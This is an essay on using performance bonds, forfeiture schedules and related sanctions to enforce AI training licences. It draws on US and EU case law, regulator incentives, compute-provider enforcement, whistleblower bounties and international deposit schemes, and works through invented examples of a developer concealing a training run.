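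Cover for harm alone can also weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions, though to a lesser degree. Suppose skipping a precaution raises the chance of a $500 million damages claim from 1% to 2%. An uninsured developer would expect to lose another $5 million, while one whose investors pay the whole claim would lose nothing unless the interest it pays them rose. A licence could require catastrophe cover, as AI Frontiers suggests, but make the developer pay the first $100 million of any claim. It should also forbid the developer from insuring against forfeiture.

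## How a claim is decided and collected

Even when a bank or surety is ready to pay, somebody has to decide whether the licensee broke the licence. That could take an afternoon if the licensee failed to file a hash. The compute gap described earlier would be much harder to judge, because the licensee declared 20% fewer operations than the regulator expected, and the difference could be due to a concealed training run or just slow software. If the regulator treated the gap as a concealed run lasting four months or more, the schedule would entitle it to the whole $500 million.

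### From finding to payment

A claim over the gap might go through the steps below. The time limits are assumptions.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Inspectors time a re-run on the licensee's own cluster and conclude that more than 10% of the chip-hours are unexplained | 30 days |
| Notice | The regulator tells the licensee and the surety which condition it believes the licensee broke, and supplies its evidence | 5 days |
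| Cure | The licensee explains the gap or corrects its records (it can't cure a concealed run, only show that there wasn't one) | 30 days |
| Decision | An adjudicator hears both sides' experts and applies the forfeiture schedule | 90 days |
| Demand | The regulator sends the bank or surety the decision and any other documents the bond requires | 5 days |
| Payment | The bank or surety pays, then bills the licensee | 10 days |
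| Appeal | A court reviews the decision and orders a refund if the licensee wins | A year or more |

The steps before the appeal take 170 days. If inspectors started work on day 150 of the 289-day run, the money would arrive on day 320, after training had finished. The licence should therefore keep the bond in force past its normal release date for any claim already notified.

The notice has to be specific enough for the licensee to answer it. The regulator should explain how it counted operations, what utilisation it expected and which hours it can't account for.

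The FCC, the agency behind the satellite bonds, uses a similar sequence to penalise phone companies, though without a bond. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) describes the steps. The FCC sends a notice of apparent liability that identifies the rules and the facts. The company can reply in writing, and the FCC then decides whether the company is liable and for how much.

In that case, news reports in 2018 revealed security failures in programmes through which AT&T and Verizon sold customers' location data. One Missouri sheriff obtained data after uploading irrelevant documents in place of a legal authorisation. The FCC issued its notices in 2020 and its orders in 2024. The orders were for about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon, whose penalty the FCC had reduced after reading the company's reply. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, eight years after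 the news reports, which is about ten times the length of the invented training run.

### Collecting before or after the hearing

A letter of credit could let the regulator collect as soon as it certified a breach, leaving the licensee to sue for a refund. The licensee could not then use a long hearing to delay payment. US states can likewise collect taxes before a dispute over them is resolved, provided the taxpayer has a reliable way to get the money back.

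Collecting first on a compute gap would often take money from honest companies. Suppose that 5 of every 100 licensees conceal a training run, and the gap test catches half of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones. The test would then flag about 12 companies, of which 9 or 10 would be honest, so roughly four out of five early collections would be mistakes.

A refund wouldn't fully compensate the licensee. Even with 4% interest, two years without the money would cost it $80 million at the cost of capital used earlier. The licence would also require it to restore the bond within 15 days, so it would have to find another $500 million while it waited for the refund. A start-up might not survive that, even if it eventually won.

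A refund can take more than a decade. Intel paid a €1.06 billion EU competition fine in 2009, and an EU court annulled it in 2022. Companies that appeal against such fines can usually secure the amount with a bank guarantee to the European Commission instead of paying provisionally.

A hearing before payment is safer for an honest licensee, but it can also reward a dishonest one for delay, depending on the form of the bond. A licensee that has deposited cash can't use the money during the hearing, so it gains little by delaying, especially if a successful claim includes the interest on the deposit. A licensee with a surety bond still has the use of $500 million, worth $60 million a year at a 12% cost of capital, and might pay only $8 million a year in premiums. It could spend much of the $52 million difference on legal fees to prolong the hearing and still gain from the delay.

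The regulator should probably be able to collect quickly when a document proves the breach, as with an unfiled hash, but only after a hearing for the compute gap. The US Constitution, however, may require the regulator to offer a trial in both cases.

### Why courts stopped enforcing penal bonds

English lenders once used penal bonds that doubled the debt if the borrower paid late. Judges came to see this as oppressive and limited the lender to its actual loss. Lawyers for a bankrupt railroad's creditors traced this history in *Clark v. Barnard*, an 1883 U.S. Supreme Court case. They argued that a statute from the reign of William III directed juries to assess the real damage from each breach, but that it had little effect until 1790, when the courts settled that lenders had to follow it. A lender could still get judgment for the full sum, but the borrower could stop collection by paying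 the assessed damage.

The bond in *Clark* closely resembled a licence bond. In 1869 Rhode Island gave the Boston, Hartford & Erie Railroad permission to extend its line, on condition that it posted a $100,000 bond guaranteeing that it would finish the work before 1872. As security, the company deposited a $100,000 certificate of debt from the city of Boston. The company went bankrupt in 1870 without building any of the extension. Its creditors' lawyers argued that the state should get nothing because nobody in Rhode Island had lost anything.

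The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It treated the $100,000 as a statutory penalty for breaching a statutory duty, so the state didn't have to prove any damage. The ruling helps an AI regulator, since a missing checkpoint also causes no measurable loss. The case also shows the advantage of security from someone other than the licensee, because Boston could still pay after the railroad had failed.

The decision in *Clark* depended on the legislature having set the sum and the duty by law. If an agency negotiated a $500 million bond with a developer without clear statutory authority, the developer could argue that the bond was an ordinary contract, under which the agency could recover only its loss.

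English courts have since relaxed their rule for contracts. In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi* and *ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis*, decided together in 2015, the UK Supreme Court upheld a clause under which the seller of an advertising business lost later instalments of the price because he had competed with the buyer. It also upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that a clause is now a penalty only if the burden is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in performance. That interest doesn't have to be financial, and in the car park case it was running the parking scheme.

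An AI regulator clearly has a legitimate interest in knowing which chips a licensee uses, so this test would suit a penal bond better than a test based on loss. It might allow a $500 million forfeiture for refusing entry to inspectors, but probably not for submitting a hash late. No court seems to have applied the test to AI in this way. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, studies contracts that promise effective human oversight of AI and knows of no court that has recognised the capability behind that oversight as a legitimate interest. Bauer also notes that the standard American restatement of contract law makes no allowance for interests beyond loss.

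The English rule covers only sums that become due because of a breach. A drafter could try to avoid it by charging every licensee $500 million at the start and promising to refund those that comply. A judge might well recognise that this has the same economic effect as a cash bond.

### When a forfeiture is too large

Calling the bond a statutory penalty removes the need to prove loss but opens it to challenge under the Excessive Fines Clause of the US Constitution. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. The government sought to forfeit all of it, although the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that taking the full amount would be grossly disproportional to the offence.

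*Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) extended the Excessive Fines Clause to the states. Indiana had seized a Land Rover worth about $42,000 from a man convicted of selling drugs, when the maximum fine for his offence was $10,000. The Supreme Court left it to the state courts to decide whether the forfeiture was excessive, and in 2021 Indiana's highest court ruled that it was.

An AI licensee would make the same comparison. If the licensing law capped ordinary fines at $1 million per violation, as California's frontier law does, forfeiting $50 million for missing checkpoints would be 50 times the maximum fine for the same conduct. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the forfeiture schedule into the statute and explaining why the records matter. The regulator could also point out that a missing record may conceal a dangerous run, which makes the breach more serious than failing to report a suitcase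 of lawful cash.

The US Supreme Court hasn't settled whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies. Colorado's highest court held in *Dami Hospitality* (2019) that it does, in a case about a motel that owed $841,200 in daily fines for letting its workers' compensation insurance lapse. It also said judges should ask whether each day's fine is excessive, not whether the total is. Under that approach, a licensee that filed a hash late would have to argue that the $250,000 daily charge is itself excessive.

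EU law also requires penalties to be proportionate. In *Urbán* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Hungarian rule that fined lorry drivers the same amount for every breach of the rules on journey records, however minor. The court accepted strict liability but rejected the flat fine. A schedule that increases the forfeited amount with the seriousness of the breach is therefore much more likely to survive a legal challenge in Europe than one that takes the whole bond for any missing record. The court can also cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose AI models.

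### The right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law" worth more than $20. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court used it to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from imposing penalties for securities fraud through its own judges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026), the Court reasoned that civil penalties punish wrongdoing, which makes them a traditional remedy of the common-law courts, and that securities fraud closely resembles the old common-law action for fraud.

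The Court recognises an exception for "public rights", which agencies can decide without a jury. It covers areas such as customs revenue, immigration, public lands and patents. This may explain why customs can run its bond system largely in-house, but an AI regulator couldn't assume it had the same power.

Phone companies then used *Jarkesy* to challenge the FCC's forfeiture orders. The appeals courts disagreed with each other, and in June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one. The FCC won because its orders couldn't make anyone pay. It could not seize assets or place a lien on property. An unpaid order carried no interest or penalty, and the FCC could not hold it against the company in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department had to sue within five years and prove the whole case again to a jury, which would give no weight to the FCC's findings.

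A company that receives an FCC order can therefore pay and appeal to judges who defer to the agency on the facts, or refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit. Justice Thomas agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment but dissented because he would have refunded AT&T and Verizon, which had paid in the good-faith belief that the orders were binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). He also noted that when the two companies paid, no carrier had ever received a jury trial in an FCC collection case, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOTUS Delivers 8-1 Blow to AT&T, Verizon in $100M FCC Case*.

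The ruling is awkward for a regulator that wants to collect quickly. The court upheld the FCC's orders because the FCC couldn't use them to take the company's money, but a bond is meant to give the regulator access to that money. The SEC lost partly because it could collect its penalties directly, for example by garnishing wages. A regulator that could draw $500 million from a bank based on its own finding looks more like the SEC.

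The AI regulator could still hold the bond while a court decided the claim. The U.S. Supreme Court said that the Seventh Amendment requires a company to be able to have a jury trial before its obligations are finally decided, but doesn't fix the stage at which the trial must happen. Moving the money into escrow until the verdict might also be acceptable, but the ruling doesn't settle that. To stay close to the FCC model, the regulator shouldn't demand a top-up or double the charge for a repeat breach until the licensee has admitted the earlier breach or lost in court.

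### Whether a licence condition avoids the jury

The regulator might argue that a developer accepted its procedures by accepting the licence. The Supreme Court is considering a version of this argument in *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*. The department ordered a New Jersey farm to pay more than $212,000 in penalties and nearly $370,000 in back wages over the treatment of about 96 foreign workers in 2015 (Fritze, 2026, *Supreme Court takes up appeal from Trump administration over living conditions*). An appeals court held that a federal court should have heard the case first.

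Sauer (2026) argues in the government's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* that anyone who accepts a government privilege also accepts an agency's power to judge whether they have kept its conditions. In Sauer's view, bringing in foreign workers is such a privilege, and a farm that dislikes the procedure can hire locally. Sauer's reason is that enforcing the conditions of a privilege has always been part of the executive's job, not that accepting the privilege amounts to consent or a waiver.

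Even if that argument succeeded, it might not cover a licence to train AI. Sauer limits it to benefits that people would have considered privileges when the United States was founded, and says that ordinary interstate commerce is not one of them. Training a model on one's own chips looks much more like ordinary commerce than like admission to the country. Congress could prohibit training without a licence, but that wouldn't necessarily make training a privilege. The argument would be stronger if the developer received something the government itself controls, such as an export licence or public land for a data centre.

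The justices seemed divided when they heard the case on 10 November 2026. KJZZ's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sarah Harris, said it would be "catastrophic" to send every penalty to court, because agencies lack the resources and would leave many violations unpunished. Chief Justice Roberts suggested the government was stretching its authority too far. Justice Kagan was more sympathetic to the government and said the farm had broken a condition of the workers' admission, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *U.S. Supreme Court appears split on migrant labor dispute*. SCOTUSblog's *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* lists no decision yet, and Fritze expected one in mid-2027.

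Another route would be to argue that the duties in an AI licence have no common-law equivalent. The Congressional Research Service describes appeals court rulings that support this argument. One court let the Federal Aviation Administration impose penalties in-house for breaches of its rules on carrying hazardous materials by air, because the rules were detailed technical instructions, like a building code. Another accepted penalties against nursing homes, partly because the homes had joined Medicare voluntarily and the duties applied even if nobody was hurt. A licence duty to file a hash every day fits this reasoning well.

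Other courts have been stricter. The federal appeals court that covers Texas refused to let a health agency penalise a seller of unauthorised vapes through its own proceedings, because the government hadn't shown that agencies historically decided such cases without the courts. A bond could weaken the regulator's position, since suing on a written promise to pay is one of the oldest common-law actions. In *Sun Valley*, the appeals court objected because the farm's duties resembled a contract.

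So a bond mostly moves the dispute to a different point. If the regulator calls the forfeiture a contractual payment, the licensee can argue that the regulator has lost nothing. If the regulator relies on *Clark* and calls it a statutory penalty, the licensee can invoke the Excessive Fines Clause and probably the right to a jury. A bond still has an advantage over a fine, because it secures the money during the dispute.

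Congress could also let the licensee choose between a quick decision from the agency and a case in federal court. The Congressional Research Service thinks the FCC ruling arguably supports this arrangement. Many companies would probably choose the agency for a $1 million late-filing charge and a jury when $500 million was at stake. The government can't make a constitutional right too expensive to use, so a licence that doubled the forfeiture for anyone who asked for a jury would be open to challenge.

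### Regulators that don't claim

A regulator might also decide not to claim. A $500 million forfeiture could ruin a company that the government sees as a national asset, and the company would certainly fight it. If the regulator pursued only half the claims it could, cheating would raise a licensee's chance of forfeiture by 20 percentage points instead of 40, and the $500 million bond would deter only violations worth up to $100 million.

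A legislature can also cancel a forfeiture after a suit to collect it has begun. In 1836 Maryland offered to invest $3 million in the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad. The law required the company to run its line through Hagerstown and Boonsborough or forfeit $1 million. A suit for the money began in February 1841 on behalf of Washington County, and the next month the legislature repealed the requirement and cancelled the forfeiture. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cancellation because the forfeiture was a penalty created by law, not a private contract. A future Congress could cancel an AI developer's forfeiture in the same way.

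Regulators in other fields have struggled to collect penalties. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had ordered robocallers and other telemarketers to pay $208.4 million since 2015 and had collected $6,790. The FCC had no bond to claim on, and many of the targets were small operators who were hard to find, so a big AI developer would be easier to pursue. But the AI regulator would still have to rely on the Justice Department to sue, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the department may decline because of its own priorities or its view of the evidence. Congress could avoid this by giving the regulator its own power to go to court.

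Customs holds bonds, but they are often too small. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office estimated that importers owed about $2.3 billion in unpaid anti-dumping and countervailing duties, which are extra charges on unfairly cheap or subsidised goods. Customs didn't expect to collect most of it. The government may set the final duty long after the goods arrive, by which time the importer may have disappeared. The standard bond covers only a fraction of what the importer owes. An AI bond with a fixed sum would avoid a growing debt, though the regulator would still have to win its claim.

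### Regulators that gain from claiming

A regulator that keeps the money has the opposite temptation. Economists know this problem from employment, where an employer could deter theft by taking a large deposit from each worker, checking occasionally and keeping the deposit of anyone caught stealing. Dickens, Katz, Lang and Summers (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, observed that simple models of crime imply that employers should combine large penalties with little monitoring in this way. Real employers instead spend heavily on catching dishonest workers and rarely impose extreme penalties.

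The usual explanations for why workers rarely post bonds with their employers are that workers lack savings, courts dislike penalties, and an employer could falsely accuse an honest worker to keep the deposit. A worker who expects a false accusation will refuse to post the bond or demand higher pay for the risk. An AI developer is less vulnerable than a shop assistant because it can afford lawyers and faces a public agency. But a regulator with an annual budget of, say, $100 million could fund itself for five years by winning one disputed claim over a compute gap.

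Evidence from American police forces suggests that such incentives matter. Many states let the police keep some of the property they seize in drug cases. Baicker and Jacobson (2007), in *Finders Keepers*, found that local governments responded by cutting police budgets, which took back a significant share of the seizures. The police responded to what they had left after those cuts. An AI regulator might face the same pressure if Congress began to treat forfeitures as part of the regulator's normal funding.

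### Who should decide, and where the money should go

An independent adjudicator is the most direct protection against false claims. This could be a federal judge or, if the licensee agrees, a panel that includes technical experts. Without such experts, a judge would struggle to tell whether the compute gap came from inefficient code or a concealed run. An adjudicator can't help, however, if the regulator never brings the case.

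The law could address that failure by requiring the regulator to file a claim within 30 days of confirming an unfiled hash, an unreported set of chips above the allowance or a refused inspection. Requiring a claim for every compute gap would be harmful, since most gaps would be innocent. For these, the regulator could publish its reasons whenever it decided not to claim, leaving out trade secrets. A legislature could still cancel a claim, as in the Maryland railroad case, but it would have to do so openly.

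If forfeited money goes to the Treasury, as it does under the satellite rules, the regulator pays for the investigation and trial and gets nothing back. The law could let it recover court-approved costs, such as the $4 million it spent investigating the hidden data centre, up to a cap, with the rest going to the Treasury. Developers would prefer the money to go to a separate fund for AI safety research, but grant recipients might start to depend on forfeitures too, and the regulator shouldn't control who receives the grants.

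## What must stand beside the bond, at home and across borders

A forfeiture takes money from the licensee, usually months after the breach. That may be enough for a hash submitted late or an ordinary hidden cluster, but not if the harm is permanent, the gain from cheating is larger than any bond a company could post, a government backs the developer, or the developer has moved the work abroad.

### Where money runs out

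Suppose the hidden data centre in the invented case has poor security, and a thief copies the weights. The claim procedure described earlier takes 170 days to produce any money, and money can't bring the weights back. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people control an irreversible decision only if they can block it beforehand. It also observes that independent evaluators of AI companies can look and warn, but can't stop anything. A regulator therefore needs the power to halt a run while it investigates.

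The regulator could stop a training run on weaker evidence than a forfeiture requires, because a mistaken stop costs less. In the hypothetical run, fourteen idle days would waste $67 million of compute. If the regulator wrongly stopped one honest licensee in ten, the expected cost would be $6.7 million per licence, compared with $50 million if it wrongly took the whole bond equally often. In a race, the delay would add to the cost of a stop. The same finding could stop the run immediately and begin the forfeiture process, with the bond left untouched until the hearing.

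When the prize is too big for the bond, suspending the licence may work better than taking money, because it costs the licensee time, which is what it hoped to gain. Suppose a hidden run puts the licensee m months ahead, each month's lead is worth v, and the regulator deletes the hidden model if it finds it. A suspension of s months then costs the licensee s × v. Putting this in place of the money in the earlier deterrence condition gives

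(p − q) × s × v ≥ (1 − p) × m × v.

v cancels out, so the regulator doesn't have to know what a lead is worth. With a 50% chance of catching a cheat and a 10% chance of wrongly punishing an honest company, the suspension (s) has to be at least 1.25 times as long as the lead (m). A four-month lead calls for a suspension of at least five months, whether the lead is worth $200 million or $20 billion.

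This assumes that every month is worth the same. If the first company to reach some capability wins outright, suspending it afterwards is useless. An honest company would also face a 10% chance of losing five months, which could be worse for it than losing the bond.

Personal liability falls on the executives who decide whether to hide a data centre, whereas shareholders bear the loss when a company forfeits its bond. The licence could require a named executive to sign every compute declaration. US law similarly requires chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Hidden chips would make the compute declaration false, so the evidence for forfeiture could also support a prosecution, although prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew.

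Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to record who is responsible for each consequential decision, and any objections to it, before anyone acts on it. They think a later review should judge the decision rather than the outcome, citing the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing very sick patients. An executive who could go to prison over a failed disk would have a similar reason to avoid the job or hide the failure, so criminal liability should probably cover only deliberate concealment.

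Public agencies could also refuse to buy from a company that has concealed a run. If the company earned $300 million a year from government contracts, a three-year exclusion would cost it $900 million in revenue, though less in profit. But an agency that relies on the company's models will look for a way to keep using them.

Exclusion is even weaker against a state-backed developer, because the government would be punishing its own supplier. The government could also reimburse the developer for the forfeited bond. Pressure on such a developer has to come mostly from other governments, for example through export controls on chips.

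A developer that trains abroad might not be breaking its licence if the licence covers only domestic data centres. Legislators could extend the licence to training by the company and its affiliates anywhere, so that the regulator could claim on a bond it already holds. A foreign company that never applied for a licence has posted no bond, so the regulator would have to try to restrict its supply of chips or cloud services instead.

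### Compute providers as enforcers

Many developers rent their chips from compute providers, which can cut off access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these providers help enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. A provider could refuse a large training job until the customer shows it has the necessary approval. It could also slow the customer's access during an investigation, stop a suspicious job, or close the account.

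Heim and colleagues rate closing accounts as highly feasible because providers already routinely control access to their hardware. Blocking a particular model was not yet possible when they wrote, unless the provider looked at the customer's code or data. A regulator could therefore ask a provider to cut off a company, but not to find and stop one banned model among the company's lawful ones.

Providers also have a financial reason not to act. The invented run uses $4.8 million of compute a day, so a provider that cut off the licensee for 30 days would lose $144 million in revenue. The law would have to make continuing service more expensive than stopping it. A provider could post its own bond, for example, and forfeit $10 million for each day it knowingly served a customer after a stop order. The provider hosting the 10,000 hidden accelerators would be easier to persuade, since it earns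 only $480,000 a day from them.

Some developers own their data centres, and others have close ties to their provider. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. They say a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its computing internal. But the company would then have to enforce the rules against itself, and one that has concealed a training run would be hard to trust with that. For chips the developer owns, the regulator would need inspectors on site and the legal power to have the electricity cut off.

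A customer might also split a run among several providers, so Heim and colleagues want the providers to report in a standard way that lets someone add up the pieces. They consider adoption by many countries essential, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

### The order of sanctions after a concealed run

In the hypothetical case, the regulator finds the second data centre around day 190, after two months of hidden training. The sanctions might then apply in the order below. The periods are assumed, and the last three rows depend on what the licensee does.

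| Time after discovery | Sanction | Link to the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | The regulator stops the hidden run and orders the licensee to preserve all files; the provider cuts off access | The regulator records the evidence for its claim |
| Days 1 to 5 | The main run pauses while inspectors count its chips, at a cost of $24 million in idle compute | More unreported chips would enlarge the claim |
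| By day 14 | A judge decides whether the stop order continues; the main run can resume under daily inspection | The bond stays in force until the claim ends |
| About day 155 | After a full hearing, the judge orders deletion of the hidden model and suspends the licence for two and a half months | The licensee forfeits $400 million under the schedule |
| During the suspension | Agencies award the company no new contracts, and prosecutors examine who signed the false declaration | The licensee restores the bond to $500 million |
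| End of the suspension | The regulator restores the licence if the company meets its conditions | The new bond must be in place |
| After a second concealed run or a defied order | The regulator revokes the licence | The full $500 million is at stake |

The suspension is based on the assumption that two months of hidden training gave the licensee a two-month lead. The regulator first uses measures it can easily reverse, when it knows least. It deletes the model later because the licensee might win the hearing and because the files are evidence. It should keep a sealed copy, with no access for the licensee, until any appeal ends.

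By day 155 after discovery, the 289-day run would have been over for almost two months. A suspension that covered only training would come too late, so the suspension should also stop the licensee from using the finished model or starting another licensed run.

Paying the forfeiture should never be enough to restore a suspended licence. If it were, a company could conceal a training run for two months, pay $400 million and carry on, which would put a price on the violation just as the late fee did at the Haifa day-care centres. To regain its licence, the company should also have to delete the hidden model, account for all its chips and pass a new audit. Minor breaches would not suspend the licence, so a company that files a hash two days late should pay its $1.5 million and keep training.

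Permanently revoking the licence after any concealed run would be simpler and more frightening, but it would leave the company little reason to help inspectors find the remaining copies.

### Paying informants and charging competitors

None of these sanctions helps if nobody discovers the breach. One alternative to the bond, the fine-insured bounty, pays people to report breaches. As the advocacy site Extinction Bounties describes it, a company that develops prohibited AI owes a very large fine, which goes to the first person to expose the company. Every AI lab must carry insurance against the fine. Insurers would audit the labs and charge risky ones higher premiums, and employees would know that any colleague might report them.

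The bounty addresses detection, the bond's main weakness. If it raised the chance of catching a violator from 50% to 80%, with the chance of a wrongful forfeiture still at 10%, the bond needed to deter a $200 million violation would fall from $500 million to $286 million. The informant would need only a share of the forfeited bond. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. On a $400 million forfeiture, 10% would be $40 million, which should tempt most engineers to report a violation.

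Insurers would also have more reason than sureties to monitor developers. At a 10% chance of forfeiture, an insurer that can't recover the money from the developer would expect to lose $50 million a year, compared with the surety's $2.5 million. Halving that chance would save the insurer $25 million a year, easily enough to pay for the 22 re-runs described earlier. The drawback, as with liability insurance, is that the developer pays only through its premiums.

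Perhaps the strongest objection is that the offence is too vague. Extinction Bounties says the definition can stay "a little fuzzy", with existing models generally allowed and training a more powerful one probably punishable. An insurer can't price an offence like that, and bounty hunters would accuse any lab whose work came close to it. The site doesn't answer this objection, but a licence could by paying bounties only for listed breaches, such as unreported chips. Extinction Bounties also suggests matching fines to the potential harm, up to all the money in the world. No insurer could cover that, so compulsory insurance would amount to a ban.

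Informants might also wait for the reward to grow. Each extra month of hidden training adds $50 million to the scheduled forfeiture and so $5 million to a 10% reward. Paying only the first informant discourages waiting, because a colleague may report first. The law would have to deny the reward to anyone who had arranged the breach.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. This would give competitors a reason to watch one another. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its compute, parameter count and AI revenue. The proposal is modelled on the state guaranty associations that cover the obligations of failed insurance companies.

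For example, a developer with $4 billion in assets might cause $10 billion of damage. The other developers would owe the remaining $6 billion, and one with a quarter of the risk would owe $1.5 billion. If that developer could reduce the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%, it would save $15 million on average. This is a modest sum for a frontier developer, but it could pay for some joint safety research or audits. Friedman expects companies to make such agreements and suggests an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that they are legal.

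The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its competitors will pay for them. Friedman replies that competitors would pay only after the responsible company had exhausted its own resources, so it would still lose everything. He admits that it may be unwise to let a company fail if, say, it is close to a safety breakthrough, and suggests alternatives such as making it repay its competitors over time. He also points out that moral hazard already exists, since a company that can't pay for a disaster leaves the cost to its victims.

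This reply is fairly convincing, but as with the pooled bond, developers are unlikely to let competitors inspect their data centres. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also depends on courts finding developers liable. And some disasters would cost more than the whole industry could pay. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

| Design | Who looks for the breach | Who bears the loss | Result if the hidden data centre harms nobody |
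|---|---|---|---|
| Performance bond | Regulator | Licensee | Licensee forfeits up to $500 million |
| Fine-insured bounty | Employees, other informants and insurers | Insurer, then the developer through its premiums | Insurer pays the fine to the informant |
| Shared residual liability | Other developers | Responsible developer first, then the others | Nobody pays |

Shared liability does nothing about a harmless breach, so it would be better suited to compensating for disasters than to enforcing a licence. Bounties fit a bond more easily, because the law could pay the informant out of the forfeited money while still making the licensee bear the whole loss.

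### Deposits between states

A government can't suspend another government's licence, and no court can reliably seize a great power's money. Climate negotiators have faced this problem for decades. The Kyoto Protocol's Enforcement Branch could impose "punitive consequences" on countries that missed their targets, and *Enforcing the Kyoto Protocol* (2007) examined whether these would bring a country back into compliance. The main penalty was a tougher target in the next period, which a country could avoid by leaving the protocol. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011.

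Economists have proposed collecting money from states before an obligation begins. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, argues that a penalty between sovereign states must be large enough to deter a violation, and that states must believe someone will impose it. A deposit, like a bond, helps with both because the country has already handed over the money.

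Hans Gersbach and Ralph Winkler proposed a variant in which countries pay an initial fee into a global climate fund. Each country then chooses its own emissions tax, and the fund makes regular payments to members according to how much they cut their emissions. This rewards even partial effort, whereas a country gets an ordinary deposit back only if it keeps its promise.

An invented example shows why the deposit matters. Suppose each of five countries can spend $10 billion on cutting emissions, and each country's spending brings $4 billion of benefits to each of the five. If they all do it, each receives $20 billion for its $10 billion. But any one country would do better by dropping out, since it would save $10 billion and lose only $4 billion. A deposit of more than $6 billion removes that temptation if cheating is always discovered. If the chance of discovery is only 50%, the deposit has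 to exceed $12 billion.

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested such a mechanism in the laboratory. Participants first decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough joined, the members chose how much to contribute to a common good, and those who kept their commitment got their deposit back. If too few joined, those who had paid got their deposit back immediately, and everyone played an ordinary voluntary contribution game.

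When the agreement required everyone to join, the group achieved nearly all the possible gains. When it required only some of them, the deposit was far less effective and sometimes made things worse. The five-country example suggests why. If the agreement needs all five, a country that stays out makes it collapse and loses its $10 billion net gain. If it needs only three, each member gains $2 billion after costs while each outsider gains $12 billion at no cost, so every country would prefer to let the others join.

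*Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) reports later experiments in which deposits still worked well when participants were uncertain about the benefits of cooperating. Even deposits too small to deter cheating helped, apparently because paying one showed the others that a participant meant to cooperate. But the money has to be simple to administer. In experiments reported by McEvoy (2008), when members had to finance enforcement themselves and could still break their commitments, contributions to the common good fell and many members cheated.

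These results are more encouraging for two AI powers than for a large group, because an agreement between two can require both to join. But rival governments have no equivalent of the laboratory experimenter, who held the deposits and returned them by rule, and whom nobody had reason to distrust.

### Who could hold the money, and what draft treaties use instead

A bank in a neutral country could hold the deposits, as one did for the United States and Iran. Under the Algiers Accords of 1981, $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets went into an account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank, to pay Americans who won claims against Iran at a tribunal in The Hague. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but the tribunal later found that it had stopped doing so. The money already in the account paid many claims, but the promise to add more was less dependable, as it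 had been with New Mexico's oil companies.

China might not trust a European bank with its deposit today. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and a Chinese deposit could be frozen in an unrelated dispute. The United States would have similar doubts about a bank in a country that depends on Chinese trade. The two governments could require both signatures for any withdrawal, but then a government that cheated could block the forfeiture.

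The amount would be another difficulty, because a government that believed winning the AI race would decide its military position for decades might give up $100 billion without much hesitation. Chips might make better security than cash because they are useful in the race. Each power could keep some of its accelerators in a third country, where it could use them under supervision but would lose access to them if it broke the agreement. The chips would lose value as newer ones appeared, so both sides would have to keep replacing them.

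The draft AI treaties rely on inspections and escalating pressure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The invented run would be a thousand times the limit. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If an Executive Council confirmed the violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or destroy the facilities involved, by military force if necessary.

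The draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. Scher and colleagues also considered paying them, but warned that this might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. A bounty that seems reasonable within one legal system could therefore be very provocative when offered across borders.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals. In one, by Robert Trager and others, an international organisation would certify countries that enforce AI standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Trade restrictions have an advantage over a deposit because no bank has to hold money and each government controls its own market. The paper recommends a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would audit large models, and governments would have to pause development if the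 institutes found an unacceptable risk. Each government would enforce the treaty against its own companies, for example through a domestic licence with a bond.

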